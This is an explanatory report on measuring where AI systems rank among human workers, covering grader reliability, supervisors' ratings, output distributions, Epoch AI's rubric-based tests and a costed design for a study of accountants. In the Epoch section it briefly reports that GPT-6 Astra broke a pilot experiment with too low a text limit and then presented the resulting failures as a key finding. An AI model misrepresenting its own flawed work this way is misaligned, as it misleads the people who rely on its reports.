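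Disagreement between experts gives a rough idea of how large v might be. If there are no ties and the two sides are evenly matched, 71% agreement between two graders implies a correlation of about 0.61 between their underlying judgements, so about 39% of the variance in a single verdict comes from the grader. In the example with a total variance of 3, the grader accounts for 1.2 of the 2 units in v. Averaging many graders' judgements would remove most of this grader variance and raise the AI's win rate from 70% to about 75%, with no change in the quality of its work. Win rates from studies with different numbers of graders are therefore not directly comparable.

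### Whether a manager would accept the work

Researchers can also ask workers to judge AI output against the standards of their job, without comparing it to human work. This is much cheaper and can cover far more occupations. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 such judgements of output from 41 language models. The output covered over 6,000 O*NET tasks, limited to those where a language model could plausibly cut the time needed by at least 10%.

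People with experience of the job rated each response from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means the work meets the minimum standard without edits, an 8 that it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it is better. Across all models and tasks, 60% of responses got at least a 7, 49.7% got at least an 8, and 27% got a 9. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' share of acceptable responses rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to about 70% in summer 2025.

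The survey included no human work, and each rater compared the AI with an imagined average worker, so 49.7% doesn't mean the 50th percentile. If raters saw real workers' output without knowing its source, they might give an 8 to 70% of it, which would put the models below the typical worker, or to 30%, which would put them above. The 49.7% is also an average across models of different ages and sizes, so it doesn't describe any particular system.

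In the survey, a task that took people ten times as long was only about 7 percentage points less likely to get an acceptable response from a model. The slope in METR's data on completion times was about four times as steep. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason may be that METR's tasks have more clear-cut answers. The survey's design may also matter, since every task had to fit in one prompt and models had to answer in at most 700 words. A week-long project that fits those limits has probably lost much of what made it take a week. Still, human completion time seems to be a poorer guide to difficulty for AI in general office work than in software.

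### The right order on the wrong scale

Expert judgements are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to grade instead. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested how well this works against ratings from the same survey, which they had helped to run. They compared 33 grading set-ups, using models from six families, with 4,501 workers' ratings.

The automated graders put responses in roughly the right order. When a worker had rated one response to a task above another, the typical set-up agreed 63% of the time and the best one 66%, which is better than chance but not impressive. A simple statistical formula, trained on other ratings from the survey and using only the words in a response, reached 64% without knowing the occupation. Each response had only one human rating, so it is unclear how often two workers would have agreed.

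The scores were much further apart. Workers rated 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while Claude Opus 4.7 rated 3.0% of the same responses acceptable and Llama-3.3-70B rated 97.9%.

Lyu and Thompson use an example of five case summaries to show how a grader can rank work correctly but score it at the wrong level. A paralegal scores the summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an automated grader scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both put the summaries in the same order, but the paralegal accepts three and the grader accepts none. A grader that only gets the order right can't apply a pass mark, because a pass mark is a point on the scale.

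Correcting the average score isn't enough either. GPT-OSS-120B's ratings averaged only 0.12 points above the workers', but they clustered near the pass mark, and it accepted 78.4% of responses. Lyu and Thompson could match the overall acceptance rate by adjusting the graders specifically to do so. But a constant that didn't use the graders' scores did about as well, and the adjusted scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. An adjusted grader can therefore accept the right share of work but still be poor at identifying which pieces are acceptable.

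Helping a grader order responses better can make its other results worse. Lyu and Thompson showed one specially trained grader all the responses to a task together, along with worked examples, instead of one response at a time. It ordered the responses better, but the correlation between its average scores for occupations and the workers' averages fell from 0.25 to 0.09. This is probably because it mostly ranked the responses within each set. The best of five poor answers then gets about the same score as the best of five good ones, so occupations where AI does badly look like those where it does well. The workers' averages for occupations were also very unreliable, so even an excellent grader might have had a low correlation with them.

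A percentile is the share of workers the AI outscores, so a ranking is enough to calculate it if the same grader ranks the AI's work and many workers' work on the same task. But the survey's graders ranked only AI responses, and even a perfect ranking of those doesn't show where human work would fall among them.

The scale becomes essential when the human and AI scores come from different graders. Suppose experts have scored a group of accountants on the nine-point scale, with an average of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and would give an AI's work 7.5. That puts the AI at the 84th percentile. The median set-up in the audit scored work 1.18 points lower than people did, so it would give the AI 6.32, which is the 43rd percentile. Claude Opus 4.7 scored work 3.23 points lower, so its grade would put the AI at the 1st percentile. The percentiles could differ this much even if all three graders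 ranked a set of AI systems in exactly the same order.

Combining results across tasks also requires a scale. If an AI narrowly beats an accountant on six tasks and does disastrously on four, counting wins alone would rank the AI higher. A fair average has to account for the size of each gap, and a point has to mean the same thing on every task.

Having one grader score both the AI's and the workers' output, without labels, removes any error that affects both equally. But a grader who prefers AI-written work would still raise the AI's percentile, even if they scored the workers' output perfectly.

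## Supervisors' ratings, output records and employers' own standards

A blind comparison ranks an AI against whoever supplied the human work. Saying that the AI matches a worker at the 90th percentile also requires knowing which workers are at that level. Most employers rely on supervisors' ratings for this, and some can count what each worker produces. Both separate strong workers from weak ones better than chance, but neither can reliably identify the top tenth.

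### How far two supervisors agree

Researchers usually measure the reliability of ratings by having two supervisors rate the same workers independently and correlating the results. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996) pooled the available studies in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* to get the long-used figure of 0.52. That figure depends heavily on a study of supervisors at 79 companies that Hannah Rothstein published in 1990. Her study supplied more than two-thirds of the 14,650 people in the analysis, according to Salgado and Moscoso's *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2019).

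Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, combined 132 samples using a method that stops very large studies from dominating the average. They found an average interrater reliability of 0.65. It was higher for non-managers (0.68) than for managers (0.57), perhaps because managers' work is harder to observe. The people rated in Rothstein's study were themselves supervisors, which may explain part of the gap between the old figure and the new one. Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to use a figure for the job or workplace they are studying rather than one average for all jobs.

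Salgado and Moscoso found that supervisors' ratings were more reliable when given only for research (a reliability of 0.61) than when employers used them for decisions such as pay and promotion (0.45).

The last column of the table converts these correlations into something closer to a percentile claim. It shows the chance that a second supervisor would put a worker in the top tenth if the first supervisor did, assuming that ratings follow bell curves.

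| Ratings | Reliability | Chance that a second supervisor agrees on the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| For pay, promotion and similar decisions (Salgado and Moscoso) | 0.45 | 29% |
| All jobs, 1996 estimate | 0.52 | 34% |
| Managers (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.57 | 37% |
| For research only (Salgado and Moscoso) | 0.61 | 40% |
| All jobs, 2024 estimate | 0.65 | 43% |
| Non-managers (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.68 | 45% |

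Even in the best case, the second supervisor's top tenth would leave out more than half of the people in the first supervisor's top tenth. So if a company offers its "top 10%" for a comparison with AI, another manager would have chosen quite a different group.

Supervisors agree with their own earlier ratings much more than with each other's. In the 1996 analysis, ratings that the same supervisor gave at different times correlated at 0.81. Each supervisor has a fairly stable opinion of a worker, so the low agreement between supervisors comes mainly from differences in those opinions, not from carelessness or changes of mood.

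Workers' ratings of themselves are a worse guide. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), a meta-analysis with data on more than 37,000 people, found a correlation of only 0.22 between workers' self-ratings and their supervisors' ratings of them, or 0.34 after correcting for measurement error. In Western samples, people also rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did, so a typical self-rating would fall at about the 63rd percentile of supervisors' ratings. A study that recruits "high performers" through their own online profiles therefore has little evidence that they perform well.

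### What else affects a rating

Some supervisors give higher marks than others for the same work, which psychologists call leniency. Suppose a firm has two offices with equally good accountants. One supervisor's ratings average 8 out of 10 and the other's 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each office. If the firm pools the ratings, about 95% of the top tenth will come from the lenient supervisor's office. Ranking people within each office removes the effect of leniency, but it also removes any real difference between the offices.

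Halo is the tendency for one overall impression to influence every score. An accountant who is friendly and punctual may also get high marks for spotting fraud, even if they have never encountered any. Separate ratings for ten tasks can then be close to one rating repeated ten times, and they can't show which tasks an accountant is bad at. This would particularly distort a comparison with AI systems, whose strengths and weaknesses are often very uneven.

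Supervisors can also have different standards. If one cares most about speed and another about accuracy, they can rank the same two workers in opposite orders, even if both have watched carefully and neither is lenient.

Many supervisors also use only part of the rating scale. If a quarter of the staff get 5 out of 5, the formula for ties puts all of them at the 87.5th percentile, so nobody reaches the 90th.

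The purpose of a rating probably affects its reliability in several of these ways. A manager who wants to motivate a struggling employee, or avoid a quarrel, has a reason to rate generously. Salgado and Moscoso cite studies in which ratings made for administrative decisions were more lenient and showed more halo than ratings made for research. A researcher ranking a firm's accountants should therefore collect new, confidential ratings rather than copy old ones from personnel files. By the averaging formula, two research ratings of each worker are about as reliable as four administrative ones.

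Researchers need several raters per worker to separate these effects from real performance. If two supervisors rate the same three accountants, and one gives 8, 7 and 6 while the other gives 6, 5 and 4, they differ only in leniency. If the second gives 5, 6 and 4 instead, they also disagree about who is best. In most firms each worker has only one supervisor, so nobody can tell a lenient supervisor from one with a strong team. One solution is to have every supervisor rate the same few samples of work, which shows how harshly each one marks.

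When several raters score workers on several aspects of performance, a statistical model can separate the workers' performance from the raters' own tendencies. It attributes a high score to the worker's performance if the other raters also gave high scores, and to the rater if only that rater scored the worker highly and did so on every aspect. Halo therefore counts as part of the rater's tendencies. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings*, applied this approach to two data sets covering about 4,500 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers rated themselves. The individual rater's tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one set and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance accounted for only 21% and 25%.

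Those results probably understate how reliable supervisors' ratings are, since bosses, peers and subordinates see different sides of a manager, and two bosses usually agree more than a boss and a subordinate do. But they show why a single person's rating is weak evidence, even when that person works with the manager every day.

### Whether disagreement is error

Averaging the ratings of several supervisors makes them more reliable. Under the averaging formula given earlier, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k raters with a reliability of r each has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). If a single rater's reliability is 0.5, the average has a reliability of 0.67 with two supervisors, 0.8 with four and 0.9 with nine. Few workers have even four supervisors who know their work.

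The formula treats all disagreement as error, and psychologists have argued about that for decades. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater Correlations Do Not Estimate the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, objected that supervisors differ systematically in what they see and what they want a rating to achieve, so their disagreement is not random, and their agreement may come from a shared bias. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied the same year, in *Reliability Is Not Validity and Validity Is Not Reliability*, that an impression peculiar to one supervisor, however stable, is error for anyone who wants to know how good the worker is.

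Two invented cases show how the correlation between raters can mislead. In the first, one partner at an accounting firm sees only how the accountants deal with clients, and another sees only the books. Both judge perfectly, and the two skills correlate at 0.5, so the partners' ratings do too. Spearman–Brown then gives the average of the two ratings a reliability of 0.67, even though neither rating contains any error. If the two skills matter equally, the average measures overall performance exactly.

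In the second case, half of the variance in ratings comes from performance, 20% from a liking for cheerful people that all the supervisors share, and 30% from individual error. The correlation between two supervisors' ratings is 0.7, so the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.90 for the average of four, but only 65% of the variance in that average comes from performance. Adding more supervisors cannot raise that share above 71%, because averaging does not remove a preference they all share.

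The choice of reliability figure also affects estimates of how well a test predicts true performance, because researchers often calculate them by dividing the test's correlation with ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability. For example, the uncorrected correlation between work-sample tests and job performance is 0.26, which rises to 0.36 with a reliability of 0.52, to 0.32 with 0.65, and to 0.29 with 0.80. Salgado and Moscoso attribute the 0.80 figure, a provisional value, to one group of critics, and cite others who think the corrected correlations have little scientific value.

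For percentile claims, the reply by Schmidt and his colleagues is the more useful position, as long as the supervisors have watched the same work. A client who hires an accountant at the 90th percentile wants someone who produces good accounts, not someone one manager happens to like. If the supervisors saw different work, a low correlation between their ratings may only mean that each knows a different part of the job, and the researcher should keep both ratings. Researchers can easily ask supervisors which projects they observed, then compare agreement between pairs who saw the same projects with agreement between pairs who didn't. Shared bias is harder to detect because it doesn't show in the ratings, so researchers need other evidence, such as work-sample scores or output records.

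### Counting what workers produce

Output records avoid leniency and halo because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. A payroll system can count the invoices a clerk processes, and a sales database can count closed deals. But a clerk who works fast may leave errors for a colleague to fix, and an estate agent in a rich district sells more expensive houses than an equally good one elsewhere. Much professional work also has no sensible unit to count.

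Luck also affects output records, but its effect shrinks with more data. Suppose estate agents close 10 deals a month on average, and their true monthly rates have a standard deviation of 3.2. If deals arrive at random, chance adds about the same amount of variation, so one month's count has a reliability of 0.5. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a full year's count has a reliability of 0.92, assuming the agents' true rates stay the same. An advantage such as a rich district doesn't average out, even over a long record.

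Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity*, used output data to estimate the standard deviation of workers' output as a percentage of average output. After adjustments for measurement error and range restriction, it was about 19% in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. Sales jobs had considerably larger spreads.

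If output follows a bell curve, these percentages determine how much a worker at each percentile produces. In a simple job, a worker at the 90th percentile produces 24% more than average and one at the 99th produces 44% more. In a highly complex job, the figures are 62% and 112%. The same percentile gap between an AI and a worker therefore matters more in complex work, if output is a good measure of that work.

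However, the bell curve can't be exactly right for complex jobs. With a spread of 48%, it implies that about 2% of workers have negative output. A count of finished work can't fall below zero, so the real distribution must be skewed to the right or have some other shape.

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) made the much stronger claim that a power law usually describes individual performance better than a bell curve. It fitted better in 94% of their 198 samples, which covered more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes and used measures such as publications, award nominations and goals. Under a power law, most people produce little, a few produce enormous amounts, and no natural cutoff separates the top performers from the rest.

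Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the choice of measures could produce this shape. Counts of articles in leading journals or nominations for major awards record only outstanding results, and people with none may be missing from the data. People also had unequal opportunities, as when a footballer who starts every match has more chances to score than a substitute. Beck and colleagues expect a distribution much closer to a bell curve when a measure covers the whole range of performance and people have similar opportunities.

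In accounting, for example, the spread in output depends on what researchers count. If they counted only the clients worth over a million dollars that each accountant had brought in, a handful of partners would have nearly all of them. The differences would be far smaller if they counted correctly reconciled accounts per week among people with the same caseload. Both counts would be accurate, but only the second reflects the work most accountants do.

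Aguinis later helped revise the power-law claim. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared how well several curves fit 229 samples of output from workers including bank tellers, call-centre staff, grocery checkers, film directors and athletes. A curve with an exponential tail fit best in 75% of the samples. This tail is heavier than a bell curve's but thinner than a power law's, so very productive people are fairly common but extreme outliers are rare.

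Supervisors' ratings can't show how much workers' output differs, because the scale limits how far ahead anyone can be. If one programmer writes ten times as much useful software as another, a supervisor with a five-point scale might give them a 5 and a 3. Ratings can therefore form a bell curve even when output is very skewed.

### From the 90th percentile to the 99th

The shape of the upper tail determines how much more an exceptional worker produces than a very good one. The table sets the median worker's output at 100.

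| Distribution of output | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99th divided by 90th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, spread of 19% | 124 | 144 | 1.2 |
| Bell curve, spread of 48% | 162 | 212 | 1.3 |
| Lognormal, spread of 48% | 179 | 288 | 1.6 |
| Exponential | 332 | 664 | 2.0 |
| Power law with exponent 2 | 224 | 707 | 3.2 |

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. Under a power law with exponent α, the share of workers who produce more than x is proportional to 1/x^α. A tenth as many workers are above the 99th percentile as above the 90th, so output at the 99th is 10^(1/α) times as high, or 3.2 times when α is 2. Output rises by the same factor from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th. On a bell curve, each such step raises output by a smaller factor than the last.

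An AI at the 90th percentile therefore produces nearly as much as the best workers in a simple clerical job, but may produce less than a third as much as the best in a field with a few dominant stars. The top tenth of workers produce about 32% of all output under the power law in the table, compared with about 18% under a bell curve with a spread of 48%. An AI that matched only the workers below the top tenth would therefore leave out much more of the field's production under the power law.

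A firm can sometimes close this gap by running more copies of the AI. That works for processing invoices, where output adds up and three good clerks are worth about as much as one extraordinary one. It works less well for designing a new drug, where many competent but failed attempts are worth less than one success.

Skew also changes what "better than average" means. Average output is at the 50th percentile on a bell curve, but at the 63rd under an exponential distribution and the 75th under the power law in the table, because a few very productive people pull the average up. Under either of these skewed distributions, an AI that only matches average output outperforms most workers. A study that publishes only the mean of its human scores can hide this.

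For most occupations, the evidence supports moderate skew in output better than a bell curve or extreme skew. O'Boyle and Aguinis found extreme skew in unusual professions, where success attracts attention and further opportunities. Even Hunter and colleagues' own figures for complex jobs don't fit a bell curve. Researchers who have output data for individual workers don't need to assume either distribution. If the sample is large enough, they can report the actual output of workers at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles.

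### Epoch's standard for its own staff

Employers can decide what acceptable work looks like and check whether an AI produces it, without knowing who their best workers are. The research group Epoch AI has done this with its own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full test, from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

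Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on the rubrics Epoch would use to evaluate an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. If an employee had submitted any piece of the work behind the 65% average, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

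The failures often came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rubric might count this as only one or two missing items out of many, even though it made the experiment's conclusion wrong. On a design task, Fable 5.1 crammed far too much into one chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

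Newer models have raised the top score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre, so whether they meet the human standard on that task depends on whether Epoch would otherwise have used an employee or a contractor.

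The 17-point gap shows that two models with about the same scores on general tests can perform very differently at work, at least at one employer.

The tests also leave out some work that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for a test that tracks remaining weaknesses, but if Epoch removes each task as soon as models master it, no model will ever pass much of the test, even when AI does most of the organisation's routine work. The 11 tasks therefore can't be used to estimate what share of Epoch's work AI could take over. The sample is also small. Even if the 11 tasks had been chosen at random, a model that failed all of them could still be able to pass up to 24% of such tasks, at 95% confidence.

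Work that fails the standard can still be useful. Suppose a report takes an employee four hours, checking an AI's draft takes one hour, and fixing a bad draft takes two. Even if every draft is bad, the employee finishes in three hours. If half the drafts are good, the average falls to two hours. The saving grows much larger only when the AI is so reliable that nobody needs to check its drafts. This fits Hong and colleagues' suggestion that economic effects will grow as models cross the threshold on more tasks.

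The rubric scores can't be converted to percentiles, because Epoch published no comparable scores for its employees. People also get feedback and revise their drafts, while each model had one try. As an invented example, if employees' unaided first drafts averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 8 points, Fable 5.2's 82% would be at the 35th percentile of those drafts, and a model's score of 65% would be below the 1st. If the drafts averaged 75% with the same standard deviation, those scores would be at the 81st and 11th percentiles. The true average is unknown, but an organisation that revises nearly everything before publication can't assume that its staff would score 100% on a first attempt.

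### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

Agents' unaided success rates on research tasks OpenAI's staff give them have risen quickly. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents are not the only possible explanation. Such a change could account for the whole increase. Suppose agents consistently succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks go from 26% of the total to 72%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, as OpenAI observed.

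Delegation probably doesn't explain the whole rise. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on, which would tend to lower success rates. But sorting tasks by human working time doesn't hold their difficulty constant, since two three-hour tasks can be very different. A cleaner test would be to give new and old agents the same stored tasks.

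OpenAI published no success rate for researchers who attempted the same tasks alone, so we can't tell whether a colleague who scored 46% would be poor or decent. METR's pass rates on long software tasks have the same limitation.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 staff about the agents' value, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This trade was hypothetical, and it is much easier to accept on a form than in real life. The result also doesn't mean that the agents match two-fifths of the researchers. They may be valuable because they watch training runs all night, a job that a team would never give to its best scientists. In interviews, researchers at the company criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

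Anthropic's index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development work Claude leads, whereas OpenAI's figure is the success rate on work that people chose to delegate. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% six months earlier. Tasks that take people longer count for more in the index, which relies partly on Claude's own ratings. An agent could succeed at nearly everything people gave it and still lead very little of the work if they gave it only small jobs. The two companies' percentages are therefore not comparable, and neither percentage shows where an AI would rank among researchers.

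### What a fixed standard adds to a ranking

A fixed standard tests whether work is good enough to use, which is usually what an employer wants to know. It doesn't require a sample of workers, and it can stay the same for years as staff come and go. If Epoch hires three designers who are better than the AI, the AI's percentile among Epoch's designers falls, but any chart that met the standard before still meets it.

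A percentile rank can mislead an employer about whether an AI's work is good enough. If 95% of payroll clerks do acceptable work, an AI at the 10th percentile does too, despite its low rank. If only one auditor in twenty would notice a certain kind of fraud, an AI at the 90th percentile would miss it.

Ranking an AI against workers shows when a standard is unrealistic. Employers sometimes hold a machine to rules that their staff routinely break, and this doesn't show up in a test with no human results. If only 30% of employees' reports would meet every item on a rubric, an AI that does so 25% of the time is nearly as dependable as the people it might replace, although it looks like a failure by the fixed standard.

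A ranking is also harder to adjust to suit a conclusion. A developer that wants its model to pass can choose an easy standard, and workers who fear for their jobs can write a demanding one. Both can influence a ranking by choosing the people and tasks, but they can't decide afterwards how well those people did.

Epoch could get both kinds of result from the test it already runs by having its graders mark a batch of employees' old first drafts with the same rubrics, without knowing who or what had produced each one. The marks would show how often the staff meet their own standard and where the models' scores fall among the staff's scores.

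## Designing a baseline study for one occupation

None of the AI studies described so far combines a random sample of workers in an occupation, a fair sample of the occupation's work and a separate score for each person. The study designed here would combine all three for accountants. Its numbers are invented unless attributed to a named source, and a pilot would change many of them.

### The claim and its exclusions

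The study tests the claim that an AI system performs at or above the 90th percentile of practising US accountants on the computer-based part of the job. Before recruiting participants, researchers need to define more narrowly which accountants and which tasks the claim covers.

State boards keep lists of certified public accountants, but nobody keeps a similar list of the many accountants who work without a licence. The reference population is therefore limited to accountants with an active licence, and includes only those who did at least 20 hours a week of accounting work in the past year.

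Suppose a job analysis finds that these workers spend 80% of their working time on tasks they can complete at a computer. The study covers only those tasks. It leaves out meetings, supervising staff, counting stock in a warehouse, taking legal responsibility for a set of accounts, and knowledge of a client built up over months. Linked tasks could test some of that client knowledge, but the study would then need many more tasks for the same precision.

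The main professional rules for testing in the United States are in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by associations of educational researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME). *Norms and Standardized Scores*, a set of teaching notes, quotes the two rules that matter most here. Standard 5.8 requires norms (the scores of the reference population) to come from clearly described people with whom users would ordinarily want to compare their own test-takers. Standard 5.9 requires reports to give the sampling procedure, participation rate, weighting, test dates and precision of the norms. A study that recruits volunteers online and reports only their average score falls well short of both standards.

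The researchers publish the claim, the exclusions and the rule for passing before testing begins. Otherwise they could exclude warehouse work from the job after seeing that the AI can't count stock.

### Drawing the accountants

Researchers merge the state rolls, remove duplicates, draw names at random and phone each person to check that they still practise. When somebody refuses, the researchers invite another person drawn at random, never a colleague whom the refuser suggests. In the main version of the design, they invite 188 eligible accountants and 150 (80%) take part.

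That is optimistic, because each accountant will do eight tasks of about three hours each, or 24 hours of work, and people with full-time jobs would have to give up several evenings or weekends. Shorter tests may help. In *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments*, Gonzalez and Rutkowski cite a 1988 experiment in which school principals received either a full questionnaire or a sample of its questions by mail. The shorter version got a significantly higher response rate. But a questionnaire takes minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many accountants would agree to three days of work.

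*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends deciding in advance whom to exclude and why, and recording how many people researchers screened for each one they enrolled. It also recommends collecting data on experience, skill and previous AI use before participants learn which condition they are in. For this study, researchers should ask the same questions of people who refuse to take part. A two-minute call can establish where they work, what kind of accounting they do and how long they have done it.

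The researchers need those answers for weighting. The rolls show each person's state and often the year of the licence, but not their specialism or the size of their employer. *A tutorial on automatic post-stratification and weighting in conventional and regression-based norming* points out that stratifying a sample requires knowing each person's group beforehand. The researchers can therefore stratify by state and, where it is listed, licence year, but they have to adjust for everything else afterwards by weighting.

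### Forty tasks, eight per person

The researchers draw 40 tasks from real work done at a random sample of employers in randomly chosen weeks. Each type of task appears in proportion to its weight in the job.

| Area of work | Weight | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Month-end closes and reconciliations | 30% | 12 |
| Financial statements and reports | 20% | 8 |
| Tax returns and tax research | 20% | 8 |
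| Checking records for errors and fraud | 15% | 6 |
| Budgets and forecasts | 10% | 4 |
| Written advice | 5% | 2 |

The tasks must stay private, because a model trained on the answers would look better than it is. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

Doing all 40 tasks would take each accountant 120 hours. Matrix sampling avoids this by giving each person only some of the tasks and spreading the whole set across the group. School assessments have long worked this way. Gonzalez and Rutkowski describe a 2007 international mathematics test with 215 questions in 14 blocks, where each pupil got two.

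In this design, 150 accountants each attempt eight of the 40 tasks, which gives 1,200 attempts, or 30 per task. Giving everyone the same eight tasks would cost no more, but the AI's percentile would then depend on eight tasks instead of 40.

The allocation should also place each task alongside many others, and equally often early and late in the sequence. NCES's *Student Booklet Spiral Design* gives a small example from the US national school assessment, in which five blocks of questions make ten booklets of two blocks each. Each block comes first in two booklets and second in two others, and each pair of blocks appears together in exactly one booklet.

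When each accountant does eight of the 40 tasks, every pair of tasks can't appear together equally often. Each task is done by 30 accountants, who each do seven others, and the resulting 210 pairings don't divide evenly among the other 39 tasks. The national assessment sometimes relaxes the same requirement, according to NCES's *Example of a Partially Balanced Incomplete Block (pBIB) Design*. A computer can search for an allocation in which nearly every pair appears together five or six times.

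Raw averages aren't directly comparable between people who did different tasks. An accountant who averages 62 on hard tasks, where others average 55, has done better than one who averages 78 on easy tasks, where others average 80. The researchers therefore take each score, subtract the accountants' average on that task, and divide by the standard deviation of the accountants' scores on it. An accountant's result is the average of eight of these adjusted scores, and the AI's is the average of 40.

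Random allocation also gives some tax specialists an audit task they haven't attempted since college. Before the test, each accountant should mark the kinds of work they did in the past year, so that a second analysis can include only familiar tasks. If the AI's lead is much smaller in that analysis, part of its rank comes from handling a wider range of work than individual accountants do, and a firm full of specialists may not need that range.

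### Tools, runs and graders

Accountants and AI get the same files and instructions. The accountants work alone and without AI, but they can look things up and use their normal spreadsheet and accounting software. They are paid for their time, with a bonus for quality. They do a practice task first, then spread the eight tasks over at least four days so one bad day can't ruin the whole result.

The AI attempts each task ten times, and all ten attempts count. The researchers fix the model version, settings and instructions in advance, since small changes can matter. In OpenAI's GDPval study, Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work thoroughly. A developer can use such a prompt here only if customers also get it.

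Two accountants grade each product separately, without knowing who or what produced it. All graders train on the same examples beforehand, and during the study they all grade a few of the same products, which shows who is harsh and who is lenient. No grader should mark all eight of one person's products, because a good first impression could raise the other seven scores.

### What it costs

The accountants work for 150 × 8 × 3 = 3,600 hours. They produce 1,200 pieces of work and the AI produces 400. Two graders each spend an hour on every one of the 1,600 pieces, which takes 3,200 hours. At $100 an hour, the 6,800 hours cost $680,000.

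An hour per grading is realistic, since graders in Patwardhan and colleagues' study needed over an hour per comparison. Three hours per task may be low, because the tasks in that study took an expert about seven hours on average. At seven hours per task, the accountants' study would cost $1.16 million.

The budget also leaves out preparation. If each task takes 20 hours to write and gets five one-hour reviews, and each accountant practices for two hours, preparation adds 1,300 hours and $130,000, not counting recruitment, project staff and computing. Five reviews per task isn't excessive, since GDPval's tasks averaged five human reviews each.

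### More tasks or more graders

Generalizability theory helps researchers decide how to spend such a budget. A traditional reliability figure combines all error into one number. *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) explains how to split the error by source, such as tasks, occasions and graders, and then predict how much each part would shrink if researchers used more tasks, occasions or graders. Researchers can estimate these parts from a pilot in which, ideally, everyone does the same tasks and every grader marks all the work, so that the sources of error can be told apart.

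For this study, a simple version of the formula is:

reliability = P / (P + T/t + G/(t × g))

P is the variance in accountants' overall skill. T is the variance from each accountant doing better on some tasks than others, and from day-to-day luck. G is the variance from disagreement between graders. Each accountant does t tasks, and g graders mark each piece of work.

Evidence from real jobs suggests that T will be by far the largest. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed tests of 150 Marine riflemen and 26 Navy machinists, each watched by two examiners. Differences in how individuals did from task to task accounted for 55% of the variation among the riflemen and 60% among the machinists, while differences between examiners accounted for almost none. A single task had a reliability of only 0.12 for riflemen and 0.19 for machinists. Reaching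 about 0.80 would take roughly 35 tasks for riflemen and 17 for machinists.

We assume the accountants fall between those groups, with P = 0.15, T = 0.75 and G = 0.20. Graders matter more here than in the military tests, where examiners only had to mark each step right or wrong.

| Tasks per accountant | Graders per product | Reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.56 | $520,000 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.59 | $680,000 |
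| 10 | 1 | 0.61 | $640,000 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.60 | $1.0 million |
| 16 | 1 | 0.72 | $1.0 million |
| 26 | 1 | 0.80 | $1.6 million |

The second grader adds $160,000 to the cost and improves reliability by only 0.03. If a pilot produced these figures, the researchers should switch to ten tasks and one grader, and have a second person grade a fifth of the products to measure agreement. That would cost $678,000, almost the same as the original plan. If the pilot instead found that graders disagreed widely, it would be worth paying for two.

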